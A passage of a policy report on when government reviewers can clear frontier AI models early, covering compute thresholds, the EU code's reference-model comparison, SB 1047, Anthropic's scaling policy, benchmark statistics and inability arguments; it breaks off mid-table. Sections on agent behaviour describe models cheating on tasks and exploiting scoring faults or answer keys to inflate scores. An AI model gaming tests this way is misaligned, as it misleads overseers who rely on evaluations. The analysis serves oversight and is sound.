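Reinforcement learning can also use enough compute to change which side of a threshold a model falls on. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) examines how best to divide a fixed compute budget between pre-training and reinforcement learning. The best share for reinforcement learning rose from about 20 percent in a model with 50 million parameters to about 28 percent in one with 680 million. Frontier models are far larger, so their best share may be different. But if the example model's 7.2 × 10^25 FLOP of pre-training made up 72 percent of its total, the total would be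 10^26, exactly California's threshold, and a form that covered only pre-training would omit 28 percent of it.

Training compute does not include compute used after release. A user can have a model reason for longer, or try a problem many times and keep the best answer. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter per token, so if an attacker had the example model write a billion tokens while looking for a way into a network, that would take 8 × 10^20 FLOP. This is about one ninety-thousandth of the model's training compute, but it could be enough for thousands of attempts. *Beyond Training* (2026) surveys existing compute thresholds and finds that every regime bases its duties on training compute and none on compute at the time of use.

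Distillation is even harder to detect from total training compute. A developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a large "teacher" and passes on much of the teacher's ability. Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* notes that the student can be nearly as capable while staying below 10^25 FLOP. Suppose the example model is the teacher and generates a trillion tokens of training text, which takes 8 × 10^23 FLOP. Training a 30-billion-parameter student on 10 trillion tokens, including that text, takes another 1.8 × 10^24. Even if the synthetic data is counted, as Recital 111 suggests, the total is 2.6 × 10^24, about a quarter of the European threshold, because it excludes the 7.2 × 10^25 used to train the teacher. Companies have a good commercial reason to distill models, since small ones are cheaper to run, and deliberately staying under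 a threshold is a separate problem.

Algorithmic progress reduces the compute that every developer needs to reach a given ability. If the requirement halved each year, an ability that took 10^26 FLOP in 2024 would take 2.5 × 10^25 in 2026, and models with that ability could soon fall below a clearance threshold that was safe when officials chose it. Some researchers adjust for this by using "effective compute", the amount that older methods would have needed for the same performance. But calculating it requires testing the finished model, and Heim and Koessler advised regulators against using the measure because nobody had agreed on a standard method.

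High training compute can also mislead reviewers about a model's capabilities. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer for *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that OpenAI probably considered the very large GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet. The likely error in such cases is holding a model needlessly, which further testing can correct.

### A fixed line or one that moves

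A fixed compute threshold covers more models each year. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold each year since 2020. The alternative is a relative threshold, set at some fraction of the compute used in the largest training run so far. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many models each kind of threshold would cover. The table gives its median forecasts, with 90 percent ranges in parentheses.

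| Line | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Above 10^25 FLOP, total by year's end | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
| Above 10^26 FLOP, total by year's end | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |
| Within a factor of 10 of the largest run, new that year | 15 (6–29) | 16 (7–31) | 15 (7–35) |

The medians imply about 34 new models above 10^26 in 2028. At the earlier illustrative rate of 20 staff-weeks per full review, reviewing them would take 680 staff-weeks, compared with 300 for the 15 models above the relative line. CAISI may have about 400 staff-weeks a year for this work, so on these figures it could manage the reviews only under the relative line. The real numbers could easily be higher. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) forecast about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, but it counted each large training run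 once. It therefore treated DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model its developer built from V3, as one model, though a reviewer would probably receive them as two.

The relative line keeps the review workload steady by exempting models that have not become any safer. In a summary available in September 2026, Epoch AI named xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, as the largest known run. A tenth of that is 5 × 10^25 FLOP, which puts the line just below the example model. If the largest run grows fivefold in a year, the line rises to 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP, well above the same model. One enormous run could exempt nearly all other developers' models at once. Developers keep many compute figures secret, so the largest known run may not be the largest. That error is less worrying because it sets the line too low and sends extra models to review.

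The better line depends on the danger. A relative line suits the worry that the newest models will have abilities nobody has seen before, since those are most likely to appear in the largest runs. It works badly for known dangers such as biological weapons, because a model can still help someone make them after rivals overtake it. The August framework's "state-of-the-art" condition has the same problem. Hooker proposed combining a line that adjusts to the distribution of models released that year with an index of several risk measures. The index could catch a dangerous model below the line, but the reviewer would have to run tests to calculate it, so compute would no longer be a quick first screen.

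A reviewing office can use a relative compute threshold to decide which models to test first when there are too many to review at once. It can also exempt models below a fixed threshold from review, lowering that threshold as training methods improve.

### Keeping small models out of the queue

Compute alone should not clear a model that is near the frontier. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) advises against using compute thresholds as risk acceptance criteria that feed directly into high-stakes decisions, and early clearance is such a decision. Under Executive Order 14409, a covered frontier model has already shown advanced hacking ability on the classified benchmark. A model that reached that level with little compute was trained efficiently but is no less dangerous.

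Officials can use a training-compute floor to exempt small models from review. To set it, they could take the least compute that any model is known to have needed to reach the danger threshold and divide it by a generous safety margin. Heim and Koessler suggested a margin of about a factor of ten to allow for future improvements after pre-training. If the least compute needed were 5 × 10^25, that margin would put the floor at 5 × 10^24. They also cited estimates that such improvements can be worth 5 to 20 times the original compute, so a factor of 20, and a floor of 2.5 × 10^24, would be more prudent. The compute that developers report should include reinforcement learning and synthetic data.

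Two kinds of model should not be cleared early, however little compute they used. The first is specialized biological models. Heim and Koessler report that biological design tools generally need about 100 times less compute than general-purpose models, and that the quality of their data matters much more. Biden's order set a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. According to Hooker, at least one model exceeded that threshold by a factor of six without clearly posing more risk than its predecessors, so a lower threshold does not reliably identify dangerous models either.

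The other exception is any model that its developer fine-tuned or distilled from a larger one. Low training compute usually would not exempt the cheap version of a flagship chatbot from review, because much of its ability may come from the flagship. The reviewer needs to know how the cheap version compares with the flagship and whether anyone has tested the flagship properly.

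## Comparing a new model with one already cleared

A cheap version of a flagship model, or an update that mainly fixes bugs or cuts costs, may need little review of its own if testers have already examined the original model thoroughly. The reviewer can compare the new model with the one already assessed and clear it early if it is no more dangerous. This takes less work than a full review because the reviewer only has to rule out an increase in danger, not measure the danger from scratch. However, any mistake in the first assessment carries over to the new model.

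The most developed legal version of this criterion is Appendix 2 to the Safety and Security chapter of the EU's code of practice, which the European Commission published on July 10, 2025. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed the whole code. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta is not on the Commission's list of signatories.

### The European rule

Under Appendix 2, a developer picks a "safe reference model" and tries to show, one risk at a time, that its new model is "similarly safe or safer". The code requires every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; hacking; and large-scale manipulation of people. A model can therefore qualify as similarly safe for biological weapons but not for hacking.

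A reference model has to meet three conditions:

- It has completed the code's full risk assessment, the developer found the risks acceptable, and the EU's AI Office has received the report. Alternatively, it was on the market before the code came out.
- The developer knows enough about its design, abilities, tendencies and safeguards. The code assumes this for the developer's own models, and for other models if the developer has everything it would need for a full assessment, including the parameters.
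- There are no other reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable.

The exception for older models is generous. In a statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting list OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro among the most advanced models on the EU market at the time. Any of them could serve as a reference without having gone through the code's assessment. A government reviewer should not copy this exception, because a model's presence on the market shows only that nobody blocked its release.

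The new model must then meet three conditions of its own. One is that the developer does not reasonably foresee a "materially different" risk scenario for it, where a risk scenario is a description of how a model could lead to serious harm. Suppose the reference model only answers questions, while the new one can operate a computer unattended for days. Criminals could use the new model to run an attack instead of just asking for advice, so it would fail this condition even if the two models had identical test scores.

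The new model's scores on relevant "light-weight benchmarks" must also all be no higher than the reference model's, "within a negligible margin of error". The developer may also disregard minor gains in ability that do not materially increase the risk. The code does not specify how large a negligible margin or a minor gain can be.

The remaining condition covers everything the benchmarks miss. There must be no known difference in design, abilities, tendencies, tools or safeguards that could foreseeably cause a material increase in risk. The word "known" weakens this condition, because a developer that never tested how often its model deceives people has no known difference in deception. The code partly compensates by requiring a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for missing information and measurement error, but again gives no number.

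Each comparison applies to only one version of a model. If a developer shows that one version is similarly safe and later connects the model to new tools or weakens its filters, the developer has to repeat the comparison.

*The EU Code of Practice* (Campos, 2025), a talk by the founder of the risk-management organization SaferAI, illustrates the rule with Anthropic's three sizes of model. Suppose a company trains Opus, Sonnet and Haiku at once. If it can show that Opus, the largest, is safe, and it applies similar safeguards to the other two, it has little left to do for them. Comparison works best in this case because one company built all three models and knows how they differ, and the largest is normally the most capable. But if Opus is safe only because filters block dangerous requests, Haiku needs equally effective filters.

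### The duties that fall away

If a model qualifies, its developer does not need to have independent outsiders evaluate it before release, give such evaluators free access to it afterward, or publish a summary of its risk report. If the model qualifies for every risk the developer has identified, the developer can also skip the six-monthly updates to the report that the code otherwise requires for a company's most capable models.

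The developer must still run its own evaluations, apply safeguards, report serious incidents and send the AI Office a risk report explaining how the two models meet the conditions of Appendix 2. The European rule therefore removes outside scrutiny but keeps the developer's own testing. Early clearance also removes outside scrutiny, and it saves a similar amount of time. Under the code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, which is about four weeks, or nearly all of the American 30-day hold.

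The developer decides whether its model qualifies. The AI Office normally gets the explanation by the day of release, too late to check it before the model is out. A government that used these conditions for early clearance would have to run at least some of the comparison itself.

### Choosing the reference model

The result depends heavily on which model the reviewer picks as the baseline. Suppose a developer's previous model scored 40 on a hacking test, the best model the government has cleared scored 60, and the best public model scored 70. A new model that scores 55 would fail a comparison with its predecessor and pass the other two.

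| Reference model | Highest score it lets through | Main weakness |
|---|---:|---|
| Developer's own predecessor | 40 | Holds developers that are only catching up |
| Best cleared model | 60 | Needs details of a rival's model |
| Best public model | 70 | Nobody may have assessed it |

A developer can most easily compare a new model with its own predecessor, because it has full access to both and can test them under the same conditions. But using the predecessor as the baseline treats developers unequally. A company that has fallen behind must go through the full review to release a model that only matches what its rivals have sold for months, while the market leader can release small updates to the world's most dangerous model without a full review.

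Using the best cleared model as the reference puts every developer under the same limit. Companies can't apply this rule themselves because they don't have each other's parameters or design documents, but government testers who have examined both models can, as long as they keep each company's details from the other. The testers must also check what kind of release the reference model was cleared for. Anthropic at first gave Mythos Preview only to participants in Project Glasswing, a program for securing important software. The developer of an equally capable model could argue for the same restricted release, but not for a public one.

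Comparing new models with the best public model clears the most of them. The usual reason for choosing this comparison is that attackers can already get an equally capable model. That would mean the new model adds little risk, but not that it is safe. The code uses a public comparison only for security. A developer doesn't have to protect a model from theft if it is less capable than one whose parameters anyone can download, since a thief would gain nothing from it.

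For early clearance, the safest reference is a model that the same government fully reviewed and cleared for the same kind of release, preferably one from the same developer. The reviewer should also be ready to replace the reference, since it can lose its status. Under the code, a developer then has six months to find another.

### California's exemption and Anthropic's rule

The California Senate's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), as amended on April 16, proposed a stricter comparison. It would have imposed safety duties on developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or expected to perform as well as a model trained with that much computation in 2024. A developer could have avoided most of these duties by claiming a "limited duty exemption" for a model that performed worse than a reference model on all relevant benchmarks and had no greater general capability. The reference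 could have been a model outside the bill's scope that "manifestly lacks hazardous capabilities", or another model with the exemption.

The bill defined a hazardous capability as one that makes certain disasters significantly easier to cause, such as an attack with mass casualties or $500 million of damage from hacking critical infrastructure. A capability counted even if outside experts had to fine-tune the model to bring it out. But the comparison used common benchmarks of general performance, so a model that was mediocre overall but unusually good at hacking could have passed.

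Developers would have claimed the exemption before training, when they could only predict the scores, and would have had to certify the basis for their claim under penalty of perjury. A developer that made a mistake in good faith could have stayed within the law by reporting the error within 30 days of finishing training and shutting the model down until it met the bill's other requirements. This is a sensible way to handle a forecast, but it would work less well for a model already on sale, and not at all for one that people had downloaded.

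A California Assembly committee proposed eliminating the exemption, according to the Assembly's analysis of the bill, and later versions left it out. *Thoughts on SB 1047* argued that this change made the bill more costly without improving safety. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. The commentary's argument has become stronger as more models exceed any fixed compute threshold.

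Anthropic used a comparison to decide which of its own models needed thorough testing. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the company's voluntary rules on catastrophic risk, staff first checked whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one that had gone through a comprehensive assessment. Either of two findings was enough:

- Automated tests in risky fields showed a gain equivalent to at least four times as much effective compute.
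- Six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and other elicitation methods had built up.

Anthropic counted the six months by the calendar because it had no good way to measure those improvements. The official in charge of the policy could also order a comprehensive assessment at any time. Otherwise, a model that was not notably more capable needed no further testing.

A fourfold gain can represent more than half a year of progress. If training compute for frontier models grows fivefold a year, it takes about 10 months to grow fourfold. If better methods also halve the compute needed for a given ability each year, effective compute grows tenfold a year and reaches the fourfold limit in about 7 months. Both triggers would therefore have called for a comprehensive assessment roughly once or twice a year. That suits a company checking its own progress, but a government reviewer would want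 a tighter limit for a model already close to a danger threshold. Under the policy, the official could restrict further training to less than a fourfold increase when a model was just below a threshold.

Anthropic has since replaced the rule. The version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July calls for a published risk analysis when the company publicly releases a model "significantly more capable" than all those whose risks it has already analyzed in public, but it does not put a number on "significantly". The company also publishes a report on its public models every three to six months. The comparison used to determine which models Anthropic had to test in depth, and now determines when it must publish an extra analysis. An outside reviewer would find the older rule more useful, because two people with the same test results could at least agree on whether a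 model had crossed the threshold.

### What a small difference in scores can show

All of these rules depend on someone being able to tell whether one model is more capable than another. Suppose the reference model answers 60 percent of a 200-question test correctly and the new model answers 62 percent. The difference is 2 points, but a different set of 200 questions would have given a different result. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two scores and *n* is the number of questions, the standard error of the difference is

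√[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n* + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*] = √[(0.60 × 0.40)/200 + (0.62 × 0.38)/200] ≈ 0.049.

A 95 percent range extends about twice that far in each direction, or about 10 points. The true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 8 points in the reference model's favor to 12 points in the new model's favor, so the test can't rule out a sizeable advance. Even if the new model had scored 58 percent, it could still be almost 8 points better than the reference model.

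The reviewer should decide in advance how large an increase in score is tolerable and clear the new model only if the whole confidence interval for the increase lies below that limit. Medical researchers use this method, called a non-inferiority test, to check that a new treatment is not much worse than an old one. A common mistake is to clear the model because the difference is "not statistically significant". Under that rule, a model whose true score is 5 points higher would be cleared about 83 percent of the time with 200 questions, and even more often with fewer questions, which measure the difference less precisely.

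To narrow the uncertainty from 10 points to 3, each model would have to answer about 2,000 questions. The reviewer can reduce that number by giving both models the same questions and looking only at those where one succeeds and the other fails. Suppose the new model alone answers 22 of the 200 questions correctly and the reference model alone answers 18. The difference is still 2 points, but the uncertainty falls to about 6. If the models disagreed equally often on a longer test, about 850 questions would reduce it to 3.

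Using many benchmarks creates the opposite problem. If two models are equally capable, each has about an even chance of coming out ahead on any one test. Over ten independent tests, the chance that the new model never comes out ahead is about one in a thousand. California's requirement of lower scores on all benchmarks would therefore have excluded nearly every model that was only equal to its reference. Such a rule works well when the new model is clearly weaker, as Haiku normally is compared with Opus, but the reviewer needs an explicit margin when the two models are about equally strong.

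The two models must also be tested under the same conditions. OpenAI reports some of its hacking results as the chance of at least one success in 12 attempts, while many other benchmarks count a single attempt. A model with a 20 percent chance of solving a problem in one attempt has about a 93 percent chance of solving it at least once in 12 independent attempts. A developer that gave the reference model 12 attempts and the new model one could make a large advance look like a decline. Old scores can also mislead because testers get better at elicitation. The reviewer should rerun the reference model alongside the new one.

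Some tests are also too easy to separate strong models. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) quotes a warning from Stanford's 2026 AI Index that tests meant to be hard for years "are saturated in months", meaning that models get nearly the highest possible score. Two models that both score 98 percent may differ greatly in ability. In June 2026 the testing laboratory Irregular released a harder set of tests that includes breaking into a restricted network. Reviewers will have to keep replacing tests with harder ones.

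### Why one general score can hide a jump

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) tries to solve the problem of outgrown tests by combining many of them. It uses scores from 41 benchmarks to put models on a single scale, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that the index uses item response theory, a technique from educational testing that makes it possible to compare students who took different exams. The paper behind the index, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), places benchmarks' difficulties on the same scale as models' capabilities.

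In its basic form, the method predicts a model's score on a benchmark as

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*))).

Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *a* is the slope, which sets how sharply scores rise as capability increases. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 percent. A computer searches for the values of *C*, *D* and *a* that best fit all the known results. Because many models have scores on several of the same benchmarks, this method can compare an old model and a new one that have no benchmark in common.

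The formula also shows why a reviewer should not set the same margin in percentage points for every test. Because scores flatten out near the top, a rise from 97 to 98 percent corresponds to a gain in *C* about five times as large as a rise from 60 to 62 percent. *A benchmark is a sensor* uses each benchmark's difficulty, slope and noise to calculate how precisely one score measures a model's capability. A reviewer can use such estimates to choose tests that are informative at the reference model's level.

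The ECI's main weakness for early clearance is that it reduces a model to one number. If a new model gains 20 points on two hacking tests and nothing on 39 other tests, a simple average of all 41 rises by only about 1 point. The ECI is not a simple average, but it has the same problem. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* instead gives each model four ability scores, on the grounds that benchmark results reflect more than one kind of skill.

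Epoch AI also calculates separate indices for fields such as mathematics and software engineering. Its *Domain-specific ECI* notes that the hacking index includes tests that the general index leaves out. If a model improves only on those tests, its general score doesn't change.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into an index and estimated that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was 7 months ahead of the earlier trend, with a 90 percent range of 3 to 13 months. It estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead, with a range of 1 to 5 months.

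Some people had nonetheless argued that the two models were about equally good at hacking. Epoch AI found two reasons for the disagreement. Several of the benchmarks were nearly saturated, so both models scored close to the maximum. Some testers had also used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, while the version Anthropic gave its partners in April was much stronger. A reviewer who relied on the early version or the saturated benchmarks could have found no material advance over GPT-5.5 and cleared a model that was far better at breaking into systems.

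The highest possible score may also be well below 100 percent. In ExploitGym, one of the newer tests, models try to turn 898 known software flaws into working attacks. Its creators estimated that only 60 to 70 percent of the flaws allow the kind of attack the test requires, so Epoch AI treated 65 percent as the maximum. A reviewer who saw scores of 60 and 62 percent might think both models had plenty of room to improve, when both were already close to the maximum.

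Even an index for hacking alone combines different skills. Mythos Preview was much better than earlier models at building attacks from known flaws, but Epoch could not tell how much better it was at finding new ones. In curl, a heavily checked software library, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. In other software, it found bugs that had gone undetected for years, though its users were also spending far more on the search than before. Epoch knew of no unsaturated public benchmark for finding flaws in source code, so a reviewer could not have settled this part of the comparison with a quick test.

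The gap in testing matters because later models find new flaws. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face*, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol discovered several previously unknown flaws in widely used software and mobile devices while Irregular was testing it. A reviewer should therefore compare models separately for each dangerous skill, using at least one test on which the reference model scores near the middle. If a skill has no such test, the comparison can't support early clearance for that skill.

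### Equal ability, different behavior

Two models with the same abilities may use them differently. One may stop when it reaches a restriction, while the other looks for a way around it. This difference matters most for AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own and can cause harm their users never asked for.

Suppose a company's cheaper model scores no higher than its flagship on tests of dangerous skills, but in a separate test of agents, it cheats on its tasks in 60 percent of runs, compared with 8 percent for the flagship. The cheaper model would still meet the European condition on benchmark scores.

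A reviewer can't assume that a developer's cheaper model behaves like its flagship without testing both. This is a problem for Campos's example too, since a company could apply similar safeguards to Opus and Haiku and still get different behavior.

Cheating can also distort the comparison of abilities. A model that finds the answer key or exploits a fault in the scoring program scores higher than its ability warrants. If the reference model cheated and the new model did not, the reference would look more capable than it was, and the new model would have an easier standard to meet. Testers have to read samples of both models' work to detect this.

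The European condition on known differences covers tendencies as well as abilities. To apply it properly, the reviewer needs behavioral tests for both models, with limits set in advance. A new model that is weaker than its reference but cheats much more often might be safe to clear as a chatbot but still need a full review as an agent with access to other people's systems.

### How small increases add up

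A rule that permits small increases can allow a large one over time. Suppose a reviewer clears any model that is no more than 3 percent more capable than its predecessor. After eight releases, the latest model can be 27 percent more capable than the original (1.03^8 ≈ 1.27), even though none of the eight had a full review. A company that releases a leading model every two months would reach that point in 16 months.

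This can happen without anyone intending it. A 3 percent improvement on a score of 60 is less than 2 points, which is too small for a 200-question test to detect, so the reviewer could honestly find "no advance" eight times in a row.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has long used a similar system for medical devices. Under its 510(k) procedure, the FDA clears a new device if it is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, called the predicate. The predicate may itself have entered the market this way, and the chain can go back to devices from before 1976, when Congress introduced the current system of review.

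In *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011), the Institute of Medicine, a national advisory body, concluded that this process generally could not show that a device was safe and effective. Regulators had never systematically assessed many of the devices at the start of the chains, so equivalence to them was weak evidence of safety or effectiveness. The institute recommended replacing the process, but the FDA kept it. The European code's exception for models already on the market in July 2025 has the same flaw, since those models may not have been systematically assessed either.

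In *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations*, a study in the medical journal JAMA, Kadakia and colleagues (2023) examined 510(k) devices that later had the most serious class of recall. Of the 127 devices whose predicates they identified, 56 (44 percent) had at least one predicate that had also had such a recall. Devices with serious recalls were about six times as likely to have a recalled predicate as similar devices without such recalls. Some kinds of device are riskier than others, which may explain part of the link. The study is better evidence that flaws pass from a reference to its successors than that small changes add up, but a chain of AI models could have both problems.

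A fixed reference prevents increases from building up unnoticed. The reviewer compares each new model with the last one that had a full review, ignoring any that left review early since then. Suppose the total permitted increase is 10 percent and each new model is 3 percent above the one before. The third model is about 9 percent above the reference, so the first three can all leave early. The fourth is nearly 13 percent above it, so that model gets a full review and, if it passes, becomes the new reference.

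Measurement also becomes easier. After eight steps, a score of 60 would have grown to about 76, and even a 200-question test can detect a 16-point difference. Anthropic's 2025 policy took this approach by measuring every model against the last one that had been comprehensively assessed. California's exemption instead allowed one exempt model to serve as the reference for the next. Each model was supposed to score lower than the one before it, but noisy tests could have let true scores rise along the chain.

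The European code is less clear about whether a model that used the exemption can serve as a reference for another. A reference model must have completed the full assessment, and the code elsewhere describes the duties waived for a similarly safe model as parts of that assessment. On that reading, an exempted model can't be a reference. But a developer could argue that a model has completed the assessment once its developer has done everything the code required for it. A government writing its own rule should state that only a fully reviewed model can be a reference, and should add a time limit like Anthropic's six months to catch improvements that its tests miss.

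## Clearing a model on dangerous-capability test results

Comparing a new model with an old one can show that the new model is no more dangerous, but only if someone tested the old one properly. A reviewer can instead run dangerous-capability evaluations, which test the new model directly on tasks that a person would have to complete to cause severe harm. If the model fails by a wide enough margin, the reviewer can clear it early without relying on an earlier assessment.

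### From a failed test to a cleared model

Safety researchers call this reasoning an inability argument. As *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) explains it, the model poses no unacceptable risk because it could not cause serious harm even if it tried. The argument has four steps:

1. Describe a way the model could contribute to severe harm. For example, criminals with little training might use it to break into a water company and shut down the pumps.
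2. Find a task the model would have to manage in that scenario, known as a proxy task. Here it could be getting from an office computer to the control system in a copy of a company's network.
3. Set the test conditions, such as the tools the model may use, the number of attempts and the amount of human help.
4. Run the test. If the model fails, conclude that the scenario is out of its reach.

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans et al., 2024) turns these steps into a safety case template for hacking risks. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The template starts with the claim that the model's hacking abilities pose no unacceptable risk and breaks it into smaller claims until each is specific enough to support with evidence. Developers already used risk scenarios, proxy tasks and test results, but did not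 state the argument connecting them. Once a developer writes that argument down, a reviewer can dispute a single step in it instead of the whole conclusion.

The second step is the easiest to get wrong. A model's failure on a test rules out a scenario only if the criminals cannot avoid the tested task and the test is no harder than the real task. If they could get into the water company by tricking an employee into giving up a password, a model that fails to break through the network's defenses could still help them. If the copied network is better defended than most water companies' networks, failure to break into it shows little about whether the model could break into the others. Testers should therefore prefer proxy tasks that are somewhat easier than the crime, since a model that fails at those would almost certainly fail at the crime itself.

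The first step can also fail, because the list of scenarios may leave out some that nobody thought of, and those won't be tested. A reviewer who clears a model on this argument is accepting both the list and the test scores.

Companies have since written safety cases into their policies, though often for a different purpose. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) calls for one only when a model has reached a dangerous level of capability and Google wants to show that its safeguards are good enough. The framework treats a model below every threshold as an acceptable risk because it "should not possess the capabilities required" to contribute much to severe harm. A government reviewer should ask for a fuller version of this one-sentence inability argument.

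Other industries also expect more of a safety case than AI developers usually provide. British nuclear regulation introduced the safety case in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), and engineers now maintain it from the start of development until they take the system out of service. They also assess how confident they can be in each part of the argument. An early clearance based on a model failing a dangerous-capability test needs the same upkeep, because better tools could let the same model pass a month later.

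### Getting the model to show its full ability

A model's failure on a test supports this argument only if the testers tried hard to draw out the capability. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) calls for tests at the highest capability settings, with the best available supporting software, on a version of the model that almost never refuses for safety reasons. Without such a version, the results don't show whether the model refused to write an attack program or was unable to. The framework also suggests fine-tuning the model for the test if the company plans to release the weights, since attackers could do the same.

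Under Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), testers should extrapolate from the resources they have to those available to the attackers in the scenario. A lone criminal might have a few thousand dollars and a weekend, while a foreign intelligence service could spend months fine-tuning a stolen model. A test that reflects only the criminal's resources can't rule out the threat from the intelligence service.

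The computing budget alone can make a large difference to a model's test results. The British AI Security Institute ran simulated network attacks with models released up to February 2026. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens increased the models' progress by up to 59 percent, and the gains showed no sign of leveling off. Attackers can easily pay for the larger budget. At the prices in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), 100 million tokens cost between $800 and $4,000, depending on how many the model reads and writes.

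OpenAI treats any one test as a lower bound on what its model can do, because people keep finding better ways to elicit capabilities after release. An inability argument needs an upper bound, which a reviewer can get only by estimating how much stronger elicitation would add, or by testing a model so far below the threshold that the estimate hardly matters. A quick screen suits the second case. Two staff-weeks are enough to find that a small model can't complete the first steps of an attack, but probably not enough to establish the most a leading model can do.

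### What zero successes can rule out

Suppose testers give a model 50 attempts at a task and it fails every time. If its true success rate is *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of 50 failures in a row is (1 − *p*)^50. The testers can be 95 percent confident that *p* lies below the value at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

(1 − *p*)^50 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 0.058.

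The model could succeed almost 6 percent of the time and still have had a 1 in 20 chance of failing every attempt. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives a close approximation of this rate, in this case 6 percent.

Whether 6 percent is low enough depends on how often an attacker can try. Someone looking for a flaw in a program they have downloaded can run the model hundreds of times without anyone noticing. The table shows the highest success rate that is still consistent with a given number of failures in a row, and what that rate would mean for an attacker with 100 tries.

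| Attempts, all failed | Highest plausible success rate | Chance of at least one success in 100 tries |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 50 | 5.8% | 99.7% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 26% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10% |

To keep the attacker's chance of success below 10 percent, the testers need about 28 times as many attempts as the attacker would make. That is not feasible for long tasks. Running 3,000 attempts with a limit of 100 million tokens each would cost at least $2.4 million at Anthropic's public prices, about a sixth of CAISI's $15 million budget. Fewer attempts may be enough where each failure sets the attacker back, as when a failed intrusion alerts the defenders or a ruined cell culture wastes weeks of work.

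The calculation is also too optimistic if the attempts resemble one another. Suppose the 50 attempts consist of ten at each of five tasks, and the model either can do a task or can't. The repeats then add almost no information, so the testers have in effect seen five failures, and the model could still be able to do up to 45 percent of similar tasks. When a report claims zero successes, a reviewer should ask how many different tasks the model attempted.

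Testers can gain confidence with less effort by using easier tasks than by repeating the whole attack thousands of times. They can divide the attack into steps and record how far the model gets, or give it the answer to a step it failed and see whether it can finish the rest. A model that always gets stuck at the first step is much further from causing harm than one that completes nine steps out of ten, although both score zero on the whole attack. The second model might need only a user's help with the missing step.

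### The margin required by Measure 4.1

Even a precise score describes the model only as the testers found it at the time. Measure 4.1 of the EU code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) addresses this by requiring a safety margin. For hacking, weapons and the other risks that every signatory must assess, a developer must define measurable risk tiers based on the model's capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. The developer must then decide whether the risk is acceptable with the margin included.

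The margin must suit the risk and allow for limits, changes and uncertainty in three areas. The first is the source of the risk. For instance, the model may become more capable after the assessment. The second is the assessment itself, including weak elicitation and how accurate similar assessments have been. The third is the chance that someone gets around the safeguards, which matters only if the model would be harmful without them.

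The code gives no figure for the margin, but a reviewer can calculate one by adding up separate allowances. Suppose the danger threshold is a 50 percent score on a test with 200 tasks, and a model scores 20 percent. With sampling error alone, the true score could be as high as 25 percent. If stronger set-ups have added up to 10 points to similar models' scores in the past, the reviewer should allow for 35. If better tools might add another 10 points before the next assessment, the figure rises to 45, which is below the threshold, so the model can leave early. With the same allowances, a model that scored just over 25 percent would have to stay, so the limit for early clearance in this example is half the danger threshold.

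These allowances start as guesses, but a reviewing office can improve them by recording what it expected each cleared model to achieve and what outsiders later got it to do. Comparing the two will show whether 10 points was generous or far too small. The code's reference to the accuracy of past assessments suggests keeping such a record.

The margin also has to last until someone can act on a new result. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can retest it after six months and withdraw it if necessary. An open-weight model needs a margin large enough to cover every improvement users will ever make to it, which no one can estimate well.

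The code's preamble allows a less advanced assessment method if it can conclusively rule out the risk. This supports a quick screen for models far below the threshold and a more demanding test for those close to it.

### Where four companies put their thresholds

Frontier model developers have their own thresholds and will usually cite them when they ask for early clearance. They describe the dangerous abilities in words, then test whether a model appears to have them. The table summarizes the main biology and hacking thresholds at which each company requires stronger protection. The last column shows the baseline each company uses to measure how much a model helps.

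| Company | Biology | Hacking | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Helps novices with basic technical training make a known weapon | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of valuable flaws | Tools available in 2021 (biology) |
| Anthropic | Significantly helps people with basic technical training make and use a catastrophic weapon | None in this policy | Best AI models of 2023 (novel weapons only) |
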